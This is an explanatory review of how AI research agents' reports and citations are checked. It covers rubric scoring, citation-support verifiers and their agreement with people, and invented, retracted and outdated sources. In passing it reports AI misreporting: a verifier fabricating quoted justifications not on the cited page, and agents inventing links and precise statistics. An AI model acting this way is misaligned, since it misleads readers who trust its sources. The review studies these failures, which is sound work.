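Hand-picked hard cases can't show how common each cause is in general. But when Liu and colleagues had a model sort every wrong judgment in the test, the largest group made up 61.5% of them, close to its 63.5% share of the hand-picked cases.

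In one of the four sourcing failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared two reports on how neural networks can keep learning without forgetting, one with 40 real references and one with none. The report without references mentioned a "60.82% power reduction" and a 2025 article in *Nature Communications*. Gemini preferred it for being specific, while noting that its citations might not be real. The figure may be correct, but the report gave no reference to check it against, and the two decimal places made it look better established than it was.

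The largest group is harder to interpret, because "wrong" here means the model disagreed with the rubric. In one case, the question was whether small language models improve more through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or through distillation (training on a larger model's outputs). The rubric had nine criteria with a total weight of 18, and the heaviest (weight 3) required the report to explain why distillation works better.

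The report that gave this explanation scored 10 out of 18, although many of its 21 references were to the same older model and a blog. The other report scored 6. It cited 32 different sources, including recent experiments in which reinforcement learning had improved small models. All three models preferred this second report. Liu and colleagues count these choices as three errors, which they are by the rubric, but a reader who wanted the latest evidence might have chosen the same report. The rubric is based on the assumption that distillation works better, so a report with good evidence to the contrary would lose points for including it.

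Liu and colleagues recommend giving the verifier the rubric, which would prevent most of these disagreements. Combining several verifiers wouldn't, because models from every company tested made this kind of error at about the same rate. However, the rubric determines what the verifier checks for, and its writer may have chosen the wrong criteria.

### What a full score leaves open

A report with a full score can still omit anything that its rubric doesn't list. If a council's rubric for a report on a footbridge covers only the opening year, the builder and the repair cost, a report can score 100% without mentioning that the bridge is too weak for the ambulance that now uses it.

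Agents are most likely to miss points that a question doesn't explicitly ask for. Sharma and colleagues wrote separate criteria for what a question explicitly asks and for what an informed reader would expect anyway, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Unstated requirements and the synthesis of information together accounted for 45% to 50% of all failures, while agents did well on facts that the question asked for directly. A verifier using a rubric that only restates the question would therefore miss many important gaps. Writing a better rubric requires knowledge of the subject, and people often order a report because they lack that knowledge.

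False content can also satisfy a rubric. If the rubric asks for a builder's name and a repair cost, an agent can invent both. Other false statements in the report don't lower the score unless a negative criterion covers them. Longer reports also tended to score a little higher in Sharma and colleagues' test, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.28 for Google's and OpenAI's agents. The researchers think this is mostly because longer reports contain more of the information the rubric lists, which is a fair reason for a higher score, but the score doesn't measure how much of the added text is true.

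### Longer lists built from Wikipedia

One way to catch omissions that a list would otherwise miss is to build it from an existing body of knowledge instead of one author's memory. *DRBench Pro* starts with a Wikipedia article, such as the one on the Cunard Line, and follows its links up to three steps. Claude Opus 4.8 selects the links, groups them into research tasks and writes one criterion for each relationship between two linked articles. The 144 tasks have 44,102 criteria, or about 306 each, compared with about 26 in Sharma and colleagues' test. The agent sees only a general question, so it can't work through the list.

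The criteria form a tree with ten main branches, and the scoring uses its shape. Let x be 1 if the report covers a given relationship and 0 if it doesn't. For a relationship with further ones below it,

breadth = 0.6x + 0.4b

depth = 0.25x + 0.75d(0.75 + 0.25x)

where b is the plain average of the breadth scores one level down, and d is an average of the depth scores there that gives more weight to the highest. At the ends of the tree, both scores are simply x. A report that covers a relationship but nothing below it gets 0.6 for breadth and 0.25 for depth. If it covers everything below but skips the relationship itself, it gets 0.4 and about 0.56. The ten branches are then combined in the same two ways, by a plain average for breadth and a weighted one for depth, and the overall score is the square root of breadth times depth.

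Three experts rated 72 reports for overall quality, and their rankings correlated more strongly with the tree-based score (0.83 on average) than with the share of criteria met (0.60). Verdicts on single criteria were also more reliable than in Sharma and colleagues' test. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a macro F1 of 0.89 against human labels with binary grading and 0.81 with three levels. Each criterion states one specific relationship, which may be easier to look for than good synthesis.

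The best agent, Claude Opus 5, scored 57%, so the long lists expose omissions, though not all of them would matter to a reader. Four-fifths of the criteria lie three links away from the main topic, and a good report on the Cunard Line could reasonably leave many of these out. It could also include something important that the selected links don't lead to, and get no credit for it.

The links on the list depend on which model chooses them. When the researchers had Kimi K2.6 rebuild ten of the tasks from the same starting articles, Claude Opus 5's average fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. The questions changed along with the lists, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the lists alone. Still, a completeness score such as 57% applies only to a particular question and list.

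A longer list also helps the verifier catch some false statements, because its criteria are statements of fact. The verifier must fail a report that contradicts one of them, such as by naming the wrong founder for a company. But it can only check these facts against what was on Wikipedia when the researchers built the list, and a report still isn't penalized for false statements about anything outside the 306 relationships.

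## How well can a verifier tell whether a source exists and supports the claim?

A citation check covers every cited sentence in a report, including the many that no rubric mentions. Nobody has to write a list of things to check, because the report already contains the claims and links to their sources. Verifiers nearly always notice a dead link or a page about something else. They are less reliable when a page is on the right subject but doesn't state the claim. In most of the studies below, their verdicts on whether a source supports a claim match people's about 70% to 95% of the time.

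### From a report to a list of verdicts

A citation check usually follows the steps of the pipeline in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary software finds the links and footnotes in the report, splits the text into sentences, pairs each sentence with its citation and fetches every cited page. For each pair, software checks whether the link opens, and a language model checks whether the page is on the claim's topic and whether it supports the claim. Each of the three checks returns 1 or 0.

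A verifier can introduce errors when it splits up the text, before it checks any source. Suppose a report says, "The footbridge, which opened in 1911, cost £40,000 to repair in 2019", and cites the council's accounts, which give the repair cost but not the opening year. A verifier that grades whole sentences has to pass both claims or fail both.

Some pipelines have a model break sentences into single claims, but the model may drop a claim or write one that makes no sense by itself. *GANDR* (2026), a system for legal answers, includes a verifier that splits text this way. Two people with legal training found that it flagged 88% of the claims that needed attention, and that 80% of its flags were correct. They labeled only the claims that the tool had extracted, so the 88% excludes any it dropped.

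The fifteen researchers in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) agreed with a verifier 69% of the time on whether sources fully supported a claim. Many found the claims from one system, Elicit, confusing. Without Elicit's claims, agreement rose to 75%, so some of the verifier's apparent errors came from the wording of the claims.

Pairing a sentence with its citation takes guesswork too. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues apply it to all the uncited sentences before it. Agents often use one citation for several sentences, but if the passage opens with a general remark of the agent's own, the verifier checks that remark against a page the agent never meant to cite for it. Sentences after the last citation aren't paired with any source, so the pipeline doesn't check them.

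The verifier may also see a different text from the one the agent read, if the page is behind a paywall or has been edited since. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, for the relevance check. They mention the cut only for that check, but if the support check uses the same shortened text, a figure halfway down a long page will count as unsupported.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) take pages from the agent's own log instead of fetching them again. The log also exposes invented web addresses, since the agent can't have retrieved a page that doesn't exist. Someone who receives only the finished report can't use this method, because they don't have the log.

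### Invented sources and misused sources

Invented links are common enough to need checking. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), 10.7% of the links from two deep research agents were invented, compared with 4.8% from eight models with ordinary web search. The agents also gave more links per question, with Google's averaging 113 and OpenAI's 41, while the search models averaged between 3 and 24.

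More links failed to open than were invented. The failure rate was 16.2% for the agents and 6.8% for the search models. Some of these links were stale, meaning that the page once existed and may well have supported the claim when the agent cited it. A check that tests only whether a link opens can't distinguish stale links from invented ones.

A source that exists can still be the wrong one. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, separate the possible failures in Chinese legal research reports. They give each citation a score from 0 to 1 for existence, for fidelity (whether the report describes the source correctly) and for applicability (whether the source supports the claim). They then multiply the three, so a zero on any of them gives the citation a zero overall. They describe one real failure of each type:

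- **Existence:** A report cited a "Public Data Management Regulation". The title sounds official, but the verifier found no such law.
- **Fidelity:** A report cited a real appeal judgment about a family's property and stated that the court had treated a transfer of land-use rights as a gift contract. In the judgment, one of the parties argues this and the court rejects it.
- **Applicability:** A report claimed that a gift of real estate in a divorce agreement falls outside the ordinary right to revoke a gift. It cited Article 186 of China's Contract Law, which sets out that ordinary right and a few exceptions, none of them about divorce.

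The citation to the appeal judgment would be the hardest of these to catch with simple tools, because the case number is correct and a search of the judgment would find the argument about the gift contract. A verifier has to read far enough to notice who makes the argument and what the court decides.

Removing invented sources therefore doesn't fix problems with fidelity or applicability. In one experiment, Li, Xie and colleagues had a model revise 72 reports using only the results of the existence check. The average existence score for court cases rose from 0.80 to 0.98, but fidelity fell from 0.81 to 0.78 and applicability from 0.83 to 0.76. When the model also received the fidelity and applicability results, applicability rose to 0.95. Some of that gain came from deletion, since the number of cited cases fell from 146 to 74.

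Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, measured how common each failure is when models cite from memory. Fifteen models answered 350 legal questions without web access, and a verifier classified the 5,140 laws and rulings the models cited by number.

| Citation | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct | 53.2% |
| A real law or ruling that doesn't support the claim | 45.2% |
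| A law or ruling that doesn't exist | 1.6% |

An existence check would have caught about 80 of the roughly 2,400 bad citations. The models ranged from 90.3% correct for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nvidia's Nemotron 49B. GPT-5.4 was also the verifier, but a legal team that checked a sample by hand agreed with it on 91% of the answers that cited a law. Every disagreement was a bad citation that the verifier had missed, so the true share of bad citations may be somewhat higher. An agent with web search can read a law before citing it, so its errors may split differently between laws that don't exist and laws that don't support the claim.

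### Fourteen models compared

Onweller and colleagues ran their pipeline on reports from 14 models, each working as a research agent with web search. They drew 130 questions from two existing tests, but every success rate they report is a multiple of one thirtieth, so each model may have answered only 30 of the questions.

| Model | Produced a cited report | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
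|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
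| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For 12 of the 14 models, at least 94% of the links opened, and most of the pages were relevant. The share of pages that supported the claim varied much more, from 24% to 77%. All of GPT-5.4's links opened and 94% led to a relevant page, but fewer than half of the pages supported the claim. A reader who clicked a few of its links and glanced at the pages would probably have been satisfied.

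The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call "factual accuracy", measures support, as do the rates in *Deep FinResearch Bench*. The verifier gives a 0 if the page contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it, or if the evidence is uncertain, so GPT-5.4's 47.7% doesn't mean that half of its claims were false. *LegalCiteTrust* instead gives full credit for fidelity or applicability when the verifier has too little text to decide, so a doubtful citation can raise its score but lower the one Onweller and colleagues report.

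The figures also depend on how well the verifier works. To calibrate it, Onweller and colleagues manually reviewed between 50 and 100 of its judgments, which is a small sample. If a reviewer agreed with 45 of 50 judgments, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

Measured support rates can differ greatly between pipelines. *Deep FinResearch Bench* reported a rate of 86% for OpenAI's research agent, well above any model in the table, but the questions, agents and verifiers all differed. Neither result gives a general rate of support for AI reports.

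### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much research two of the models could do by setting seven different limits on the number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits.

| Maximum tool calls | Support, GPT-5.4 | Support, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
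| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's headline figure, a drop of about 42%, is the average of the two. But at every level, at least 92% of the links opened and at least 92% of the pages were relevant, so neither of these easier checks showed the decline.

The two models declined differently. GPT-5.4 lost more than half of its total between 2 and 10 calls, changed little up to 100, and then dropped again. Claude Opus 4.6 declined gradually up to 50 calls and then almost leveled off. Reports based on two calls probably contain few citations, which would make the first row the least certain. But Claude's figures fall by another 16 points after that row, so the trend doesn't depend on it.

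Onweller and colleagues think that models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. That is plausible, but the pipeline could also cause some of the drop. An agent that reads more may write longer passages that combine several sources, and the pairing rule would then match more sentences to citations that weren't meant for them. Comparing the pairs with a person's reading of the same reports would show how much of the drop comes from wrong pairings.

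A long list of working links isn't evidence of careful citation. An agent that made 150 tool calls may have found better information than one that made two, but its reader has more reason to check that the cited pages support the report's claims.

### How often verifiers agree with people

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven sets of claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported. GPT-4 reached a macro F1 of only 73% on the four sets used in the main test, even when it reasoned step by step. GPT-3.5 reached about 80% after training on similar examples.

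Li, Yue and colleagues examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors. In about two-thirds, the model had overlooked a detail or failed to draw a simple inference from the source. In another 26.8%, the model was given only an excerpt of the web page, while the people who made the labels had read the whole page. A better model would still need the whole page to fix those errors.

Newer models have improved on some of this material but not all. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 judge 160 items from *AttributionBench*. They matched the human labels on 93% and 88% of the items from a set of simple factual questions, but on only 58% and 63% of the items from ExpertQA, which has specialist questions. GPT-4 already had a macro F1 of 59% on ExpertQA in 2024. The new figures are rough because each set supplied only 40 items. But the lack of progress on ExpertQA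 suggests that the labels or excerpts are part of the problem, especially since the two models agreed with each other much more than with people.

Other recent studies report higher agreement. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three verifiers with two people, who labeled about 100 claims each. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people checked 70 clinical claims, each with a quotation from its source. Li, Xie and colleagues had a legal expert review several hundred of their verifier's judgments.

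| Study | What the verifier judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | Whether sources fully support a claim | 69% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Whether a source supports a claim | 80% to 95% |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Whether a quotation supports a claim | 89% to 91% |
| *LegalCiteTrust* | Fidelity and applicability | 86% to 96% |

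The task was easier in the clinical study because the verifier only had to compare a claim with a short quotation. When checking a research report, a verifier often has to find the relevant passage first, and the claim may rest on several pages.

People also sometimes disagree about whether a source supports a claim. The two annotators in the clinical study gave the same label to 91% of the pairs, which is about how often the verifier agreed with them. Two legal experts who reviewed citations to laws for *LegalCiteTrust* agreed on fidelity in 80% of cases and on applicability in 88%. A verifier that agrees with one expert 90% of the time may therefore be close to the limit of what the labels can measure.

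The direction of the errors differs between studies. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, 85% of the disagreements (about 21 of the 80 claims) were claims that the verifier called fully supported and the researchers didn't. In the clinical study, the verifier was stricter in every disagreement. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) documents that verifiers also disagree with each other about citations in agents' reports.

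### Planted errors

Planting errors in a report gives researchers more control over what the verifier should find. Leung and colleagues took one long report on 25 topics, including Amtrak and the history of the postal system, and altered about 60% of its claims. They changed dates and numbers, swapped causes with effects, and attached links to the wrong pages. One altered sentence calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one.

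The report yielded 624 pairs of claims and citations. Six models judged each pair, and a human reviewer checked their verdicts and settled their disagreements. By these gold labels, the citation supported the claim in only 18.4% of the pairs. Since about 40% of the claims were unaltered, many of the original citations must have been weak too.

The eight verifiers in the test rejected nearly all altered claims that stated the opposite of the truth, and about 86% of the subtlest ones, such as partial truths and understated figures. But they also rejected many good citations, from 18% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for GPT-OSS-120B. These two verifiers had nearly the same F1 on support, and the published rates imply the following counts.

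| Verifier | F1 for support | Good citations rejected, of 115 | Bad citations passed, of 509 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 21 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 54 | 12 |

Leung and colleagues conclude that verifiers' main problem is being too strict. That fits GPT-OSS-120B, but GPT-5.4-mini wrongly passed over three times as many citations as it wrongly rejected. About 43% of the citations it passed were bad, though at the same error rates, that share would be only about 4% in a report where 80% of the citations were good.

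Strict verifiers make reports look worse than they are. A verifier that rejects 18% to 47% of good citations would give a report with only good citations a support score of 53% to 82%. Leung and colleagues built their test on the pipeline from *Cited but Not Verified*, so some of the failures in the comparison of 14 models are probably false alarms. However, the error rates come from one deliberately difficult report and may differ for other reports.

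More expensive models weren't reliably better verifiers. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per verdict as the cheapest, but the differences in F1 on support were within the margin of error. GPT-5-mini, one of the cheapest, did best at judging relevance. All eight models were too strict on relevance, perhaps because the prompt also had them check whether the page provided "supporting information". With that wording, a page on the right topic that contradicted the claim could fail on both relevance and support.

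### The right case on the wrong page

Lawyers often have to cite the exact page that supports their point, so legal citations allow a harder test than checking that the case exists. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A database search can catch an invented case, but it won't show whether a real one supports the argument.

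In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs. Some alterations replaced the case with an unrelated one. Others changed only the page number, so the cited page came from the same case but usually dealt with another point. Verma gave the verifier the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, and asked whether the citation was "on point".

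Fourteen model configurations caught between 93% and 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Verma then used a stricter prompt to tell the verifier to look for any quoted words on the page and not to accept a page just because it was on the same topic. The table shows results for six configurations on court opinions.

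| Verifier | Wrong pages caught | Good citations rejected | Wrong pages caught, strict prompt | Good citations rejected, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.5% | 15.6% | 66.3% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
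| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |

The stricter prompt helped every model catch more wrong pages, but it also led to more rejections of good citations, and the size of that increase varied a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages and rejected only one point more of the good citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 19 points more of the wrong pages, but went from rejecting one good citation in eight to more than one in three. Extended reasoning helped GPT-5.4 catch more wrong pages and reject fewer good citations, though with the original prompt it still missed 40% of the wrong pages.

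A few of these misses may not be real errors. Legal analysts who labeled a small sample agreed with the intended answers 84% to 88% of the time, and an altered page number can happen to match a page that also supports the claim. These problems could explain some of the gap but hardly all of it, since the models did much better on unrelated cases.

One of GPT-5's mistakes shows how such a pass can mislead. An opinion quotes a court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context" and cites a case about Donald Trump's casinos. The correct page is 364, but Verma changed the citation to page 371, which discusses competition among hotels in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation, claiming that the page "explicitly says" something very similar and supporting this with words that aren't on the page.

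GPT-5 invented a justification of this kind for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted. A person who read only the justification, and not the page, would find it convincing. So a verifier's explanation is useful mainly if it quotes the source exactly, because software can then confirm that the quote appears there.

The same kind of software could have prevented many of the errors. Most of the citations with altered page numbers included a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words appeared nowhere on the cited page. A text search would have caught these errors, but it wouldn't help with paraphrased claims, which are much more common in research reports than in legal writing.

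Verifiers did much better in Leung and colleagues' test, where they rejected at least 86% of even the subtlest alterations. Most of those alterations made the claim conflict with the source. A wrong page from the right case usually doesn't conflict with the claim but omits it, so the verifier has to notice that something is missing. Leung and colleagues also told the verifier to reject any fact missing from the page, while Verma's original prompt didn't include that instruction.

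Agents' own errors probably resemble the wrong pages more than the planted contradictions. In the comparison of 14 models, most unsupported claims came with a relevant page. A developer who wants to know how many such errors a verifier will miss should therefore test it on pages from the right source that don't state the claim, as well as on planted contradictions.

### Where in an agent the errors arise

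A failed citation check doesn't show how the error got into the report. Many research agents consist of several agents that pass text to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, searchers condense the pages a search returns, researchers turn this material into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A claim can lose its citation or change its meaning at any of these handovers.

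Hirsch and colleagues test each agent against the text that it received, not against the original web pages. For each sentence, a verifier looks for passages in the agent's input that support it and checks whether the agent carried over their citations. There are four possible mistakes:

- **Hallucination:** Nothing in the input fully supports the sentence.
- **Uncited input:** The input supports the sentence, but the supporting passage had no citation.
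- **Uncited output:** The supporting passage had a citation, and the agent dropped it.
- **Insufficient citations:** The agent kept some of the citations that the sentence needs and left out others.

To find where an error in the final report came from, the verifier first checks the agent that wrote the sentence. If that agent made a mistake, the search stops. If not, the verifier moves back to the agent that supplied the supporting passage.

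| Agent in AI-Q | Its sentences that contain a mistake | Share of the final report's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher, summarizing several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The orchestrator makes the fewest mistakes of the three but accounts for most of the errors in the final report. This is partly because the search method counts an error only against the orchestrator when a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation. Much of what the researchers write also never reaches the report. The 84.7% can help a developer decide which agent to fix first, but it doesn't mean that the orchestrator's sources were sound.

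About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, where the sentence had a basis in the text that the agent received. A reader can't tell the two apart, because the cited pages don't support the sentence in either case. The developer has to fix them differently, since a lost citation can be restored, but a hallucinated claim needs new evidence or must be removed.

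Other systems fail differently. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cite the numbers of internal notes instead of the source documents, so readers can't look up the source. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a real source that doesn't contain it. The cited sources supported only 7.1% of the sentences that needed a citation in TrajectoryKit's reports, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent and 58.7% for AI-Q.

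These diagnoses also rely on a verifier, whose verdict matched the human annotators' final verdict on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. When AI-Q's searchers copied an extract from a single page, only 3.8% of the extracts had a problem, compared with 62.0% of the sentences in summaries of several pages. These shares are approximate because the verifier makes errors, but the difference is too large for those errors alone to explain. It fits Onweller and colleagues' explanation for why support falls as agents search more.

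Hirsch and colleagues used the results to try two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Among sentences that needed a citation, each change raised the share with adequate support from about 65% to 70%, while the overall quality of the reports stayed the same. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the gain could be partly due to chance.

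## How can a claim pass every sourcing check and still be false?

Suppose a developer fixed all of these errors, so that every citation in a report led to a real page that supports its claim. Some claims could still be false, because a support check doesn't test whether the source is correct.

*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolated this problem with 15 pairs of claims. Each pair has a true claim and a false one on the same topic, and each claim cites a page that supports it. In one pair, the true claim, citing Google, is that a search uses about 0.0003 kilowatt-hours, far less than boiling a kettle. The false claim, citing the *Hindustan Times*, is that two searches produce as much carbon dioxide as boiling a kettle for tea.

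The researchers ran batches of 15 claims through the citation check from DeepResearch Bench, an older test for research agents, replacing a growing share of the true claims with false ones. The check scored every batch at close to 100%, including the one with no true claims left. It worked as designed, since the cited pages did support the claims. A different check that searched for outside evidence gave lower scores as the share of false claims rose.

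The researchers chose pages that would pass, so the test can't show how often this happens in real reports. Some of the pairs are also less clear-cut than the one about kettles. In one pair, the false claim, from a 2019 study, is that about 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity. The true claim gives a figure of less than 1%, but for the total transaction volume of all cryptocurrencies, so the two figures measure different things.

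### Mistaken, invented and retracted sources

The newspaper's claim about kettles was presumably an honest mistake, but some sources are deliberately false. The researcher Thunström invented an eye condition called bixonimania and uploaded papers about it to see whether chatbots would repeat the claims. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*, Microsoft's Copilot described it in April 2024 as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light causes it.

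The papers contained obvious clues that they were fake, which Mind Matters lists. The lead author worked at a nonexistent university, the acknowledgements thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy", and the text stated that "this entire paper is made up". But a verifier that compares a claim about blue light with the passage on causes would find a match. It would have to read the rest of the paper to learn that it was fake, and some pipelines truncate pages.

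Retracted papers are a more common problem. In April 2024, *Nature* published a study from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research which estimated that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049. Other researchers then found anomalies in the study's economic data for Uzbekistan. Without that country, the results were close to those of earlier studies, which had predicted about a third as much damage by 2100. Others argued that the study understated its uncertainty. Its authors retracted it in December 2025, after other papers had cited it 168 times (Retraction Watch, 2025).

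Quotations from a retracted paper still match saved copies of it, as with an overruled judgment. But a retraction doesn't prove that the finding was false. The authors' revised analysis puts the loss of income after 26 years at 17%, compared with 19% in the original. A report that cites the original paper for the 19% figure no longer has evidence for it, even if the figure turns out to be nearly right.

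Tools with access to current records can sometimes catch a retracted source. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Tay turned the title of a retracted 2020 paper on mentoring into a question and put it to eight academic search tools. They retrieved and summarized the paper, but several, including Ai2's Scholar QA and the deep research modes of general chatbots, also flagged the retraction.

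Models without web access do much worse. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. They wrongly answered "not retracted" in 82% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. They made only 28 false claims of retraction about 34,070 other articles, but a model that almost always answers "not retracted" would do well on that part of the test even if it could not identify retracted articles.

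### One error on many pages

A second source is useful only if it didn't get its information from the first. If each of two independent pages has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. If one copied the other, the chance is still 5%.

*Forbes* and other outlets covered the *Nature* study, and the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, used its formula for economic damage in a set of long-term scenarios. On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to consider the retraction when interpreting the results. Before then, an agent could have cited a leading journal, a business magazine and a network of central banks, all relying on the same faulty data.

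Bixonimania also reached a peer-reviewed journal. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India cited the invented papers as real in an article for *Cureus*, which later retracted it. A verifier that checked a report against the *Cureus* article would probably not have seen the mention of Starfleet Academy in the invented papers, a sign that they were fake.

Repetition can sway a model even when it adds no new source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of tables with conflicting facts about invented people, places and companies. The models had to choose which fact was right, and most favored government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The researchers then paired a government agency's version with a social media user's and changed how the user's version appeared.

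| How the user's version appeared | Average shift in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Twice, from the same user | 30 points |
| Twice, from two different users | 34 points |
| Once, with two users named above it | 6 points |

Showing the table twice made all 13 models prefer the social media version, even when both copies came from the same user. Naming two users above a single table had little effect, even though this gave the models as many sources as showing two tables from different users, so the models were responding mainly to the repeated text. Telling them that repetition should not influence their choice helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, and all 13 had to answer without reasoning first, so newer models that reason may be less susceptible.

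### Disputed findings

The retraction of the *Nature* study did not settle how much damage climate change will cause. The revised analysis still finds that mid-century damage outweighs the cost of cutting emissions, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). Christof Schötz, who wrote one of the critiques, told Retraction Watch that the revision doesn't resolve the problems he raised. He argues that it ignores correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors say they left these out because the correlations weakened with distance.

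A similar dispute is ongoing over another *Nature* paper, published in 2025, that attributed $28 trillion in economic losses to the emissions of 111 fossil fuel companies. In *A $28 Trillion Mistake*, Pielke (2026) reruns the analysis with the original data and code, reports major errors, and argues for a retraction. This is one critic's assessment, and the paper's authors may have a good answer.

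Suppose one report states that the companies caused $28 trillion in losses and cites *Nature*, while another states that the estimate rests on major errors and cites Pielke. Both sentences would pass a support check, though no reader could sensibly rely on both. Attributing each finding to its authors and mentioning the disagreement would avoid the problem, but a support check doesn't require either.

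### Sources that are out of date

A source may be out of date, like the EVgo annual report that supplied a loss figure one year too old. Ben Avraham and colleagues tested whether fixed rubrics catch such errors. They took 20 questions with fast-changing answers and had an agent write three reports on each. One report used information up to December 2025, another used only pages from before January 2025, and the third used only pages from before January 2024.

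| Average score | Current report | January 2025 cutoff | January 2024 cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench, comprehensiveness | 50.0 | 50.0 | 44.8 |
| Checklist of current facts | 79.4 | 44.8 | 22.3 |

The DeepResearch Bench rubric didn't penalize reports that were almost a year out of date. On a question about the current pope, it scored both outdated reports above the up-to-date one, although Pope Francis had died in April 2025. For a question about the deadline for TikTok's sale in the United States, the rubric only requires a report to state the deadline, while the checklist requires the date 23 January 2026, which another agent had looked up using search tools.

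### Forty-eight replaced internet standards

Some document collections come with an amendment record, which lists documents that newer ones have replaced. A developer can give this record to the verifier, but such records often have gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether verifiers notice a replacement when the record omits it.

The researchers used Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards. They took the gold labels from the publisher's index, which lists every replacement. They drew 48 cases in which a single newer document had replaced an older one. In one, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821, the 2001 standard for sending email.

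Each question asks which document specifies a given subject on a given date. The researchers wrote four answers for each case, and only one of them is wrong.

| The answer cites | Correct? |
|---|---|
| The old document, for a date after its replacement | No |
| The new document, for the same date | Yes |
| The old document, for a date before its replacement | Yes |
| Another old document that a newer one updates but doesn't replace | Yes |

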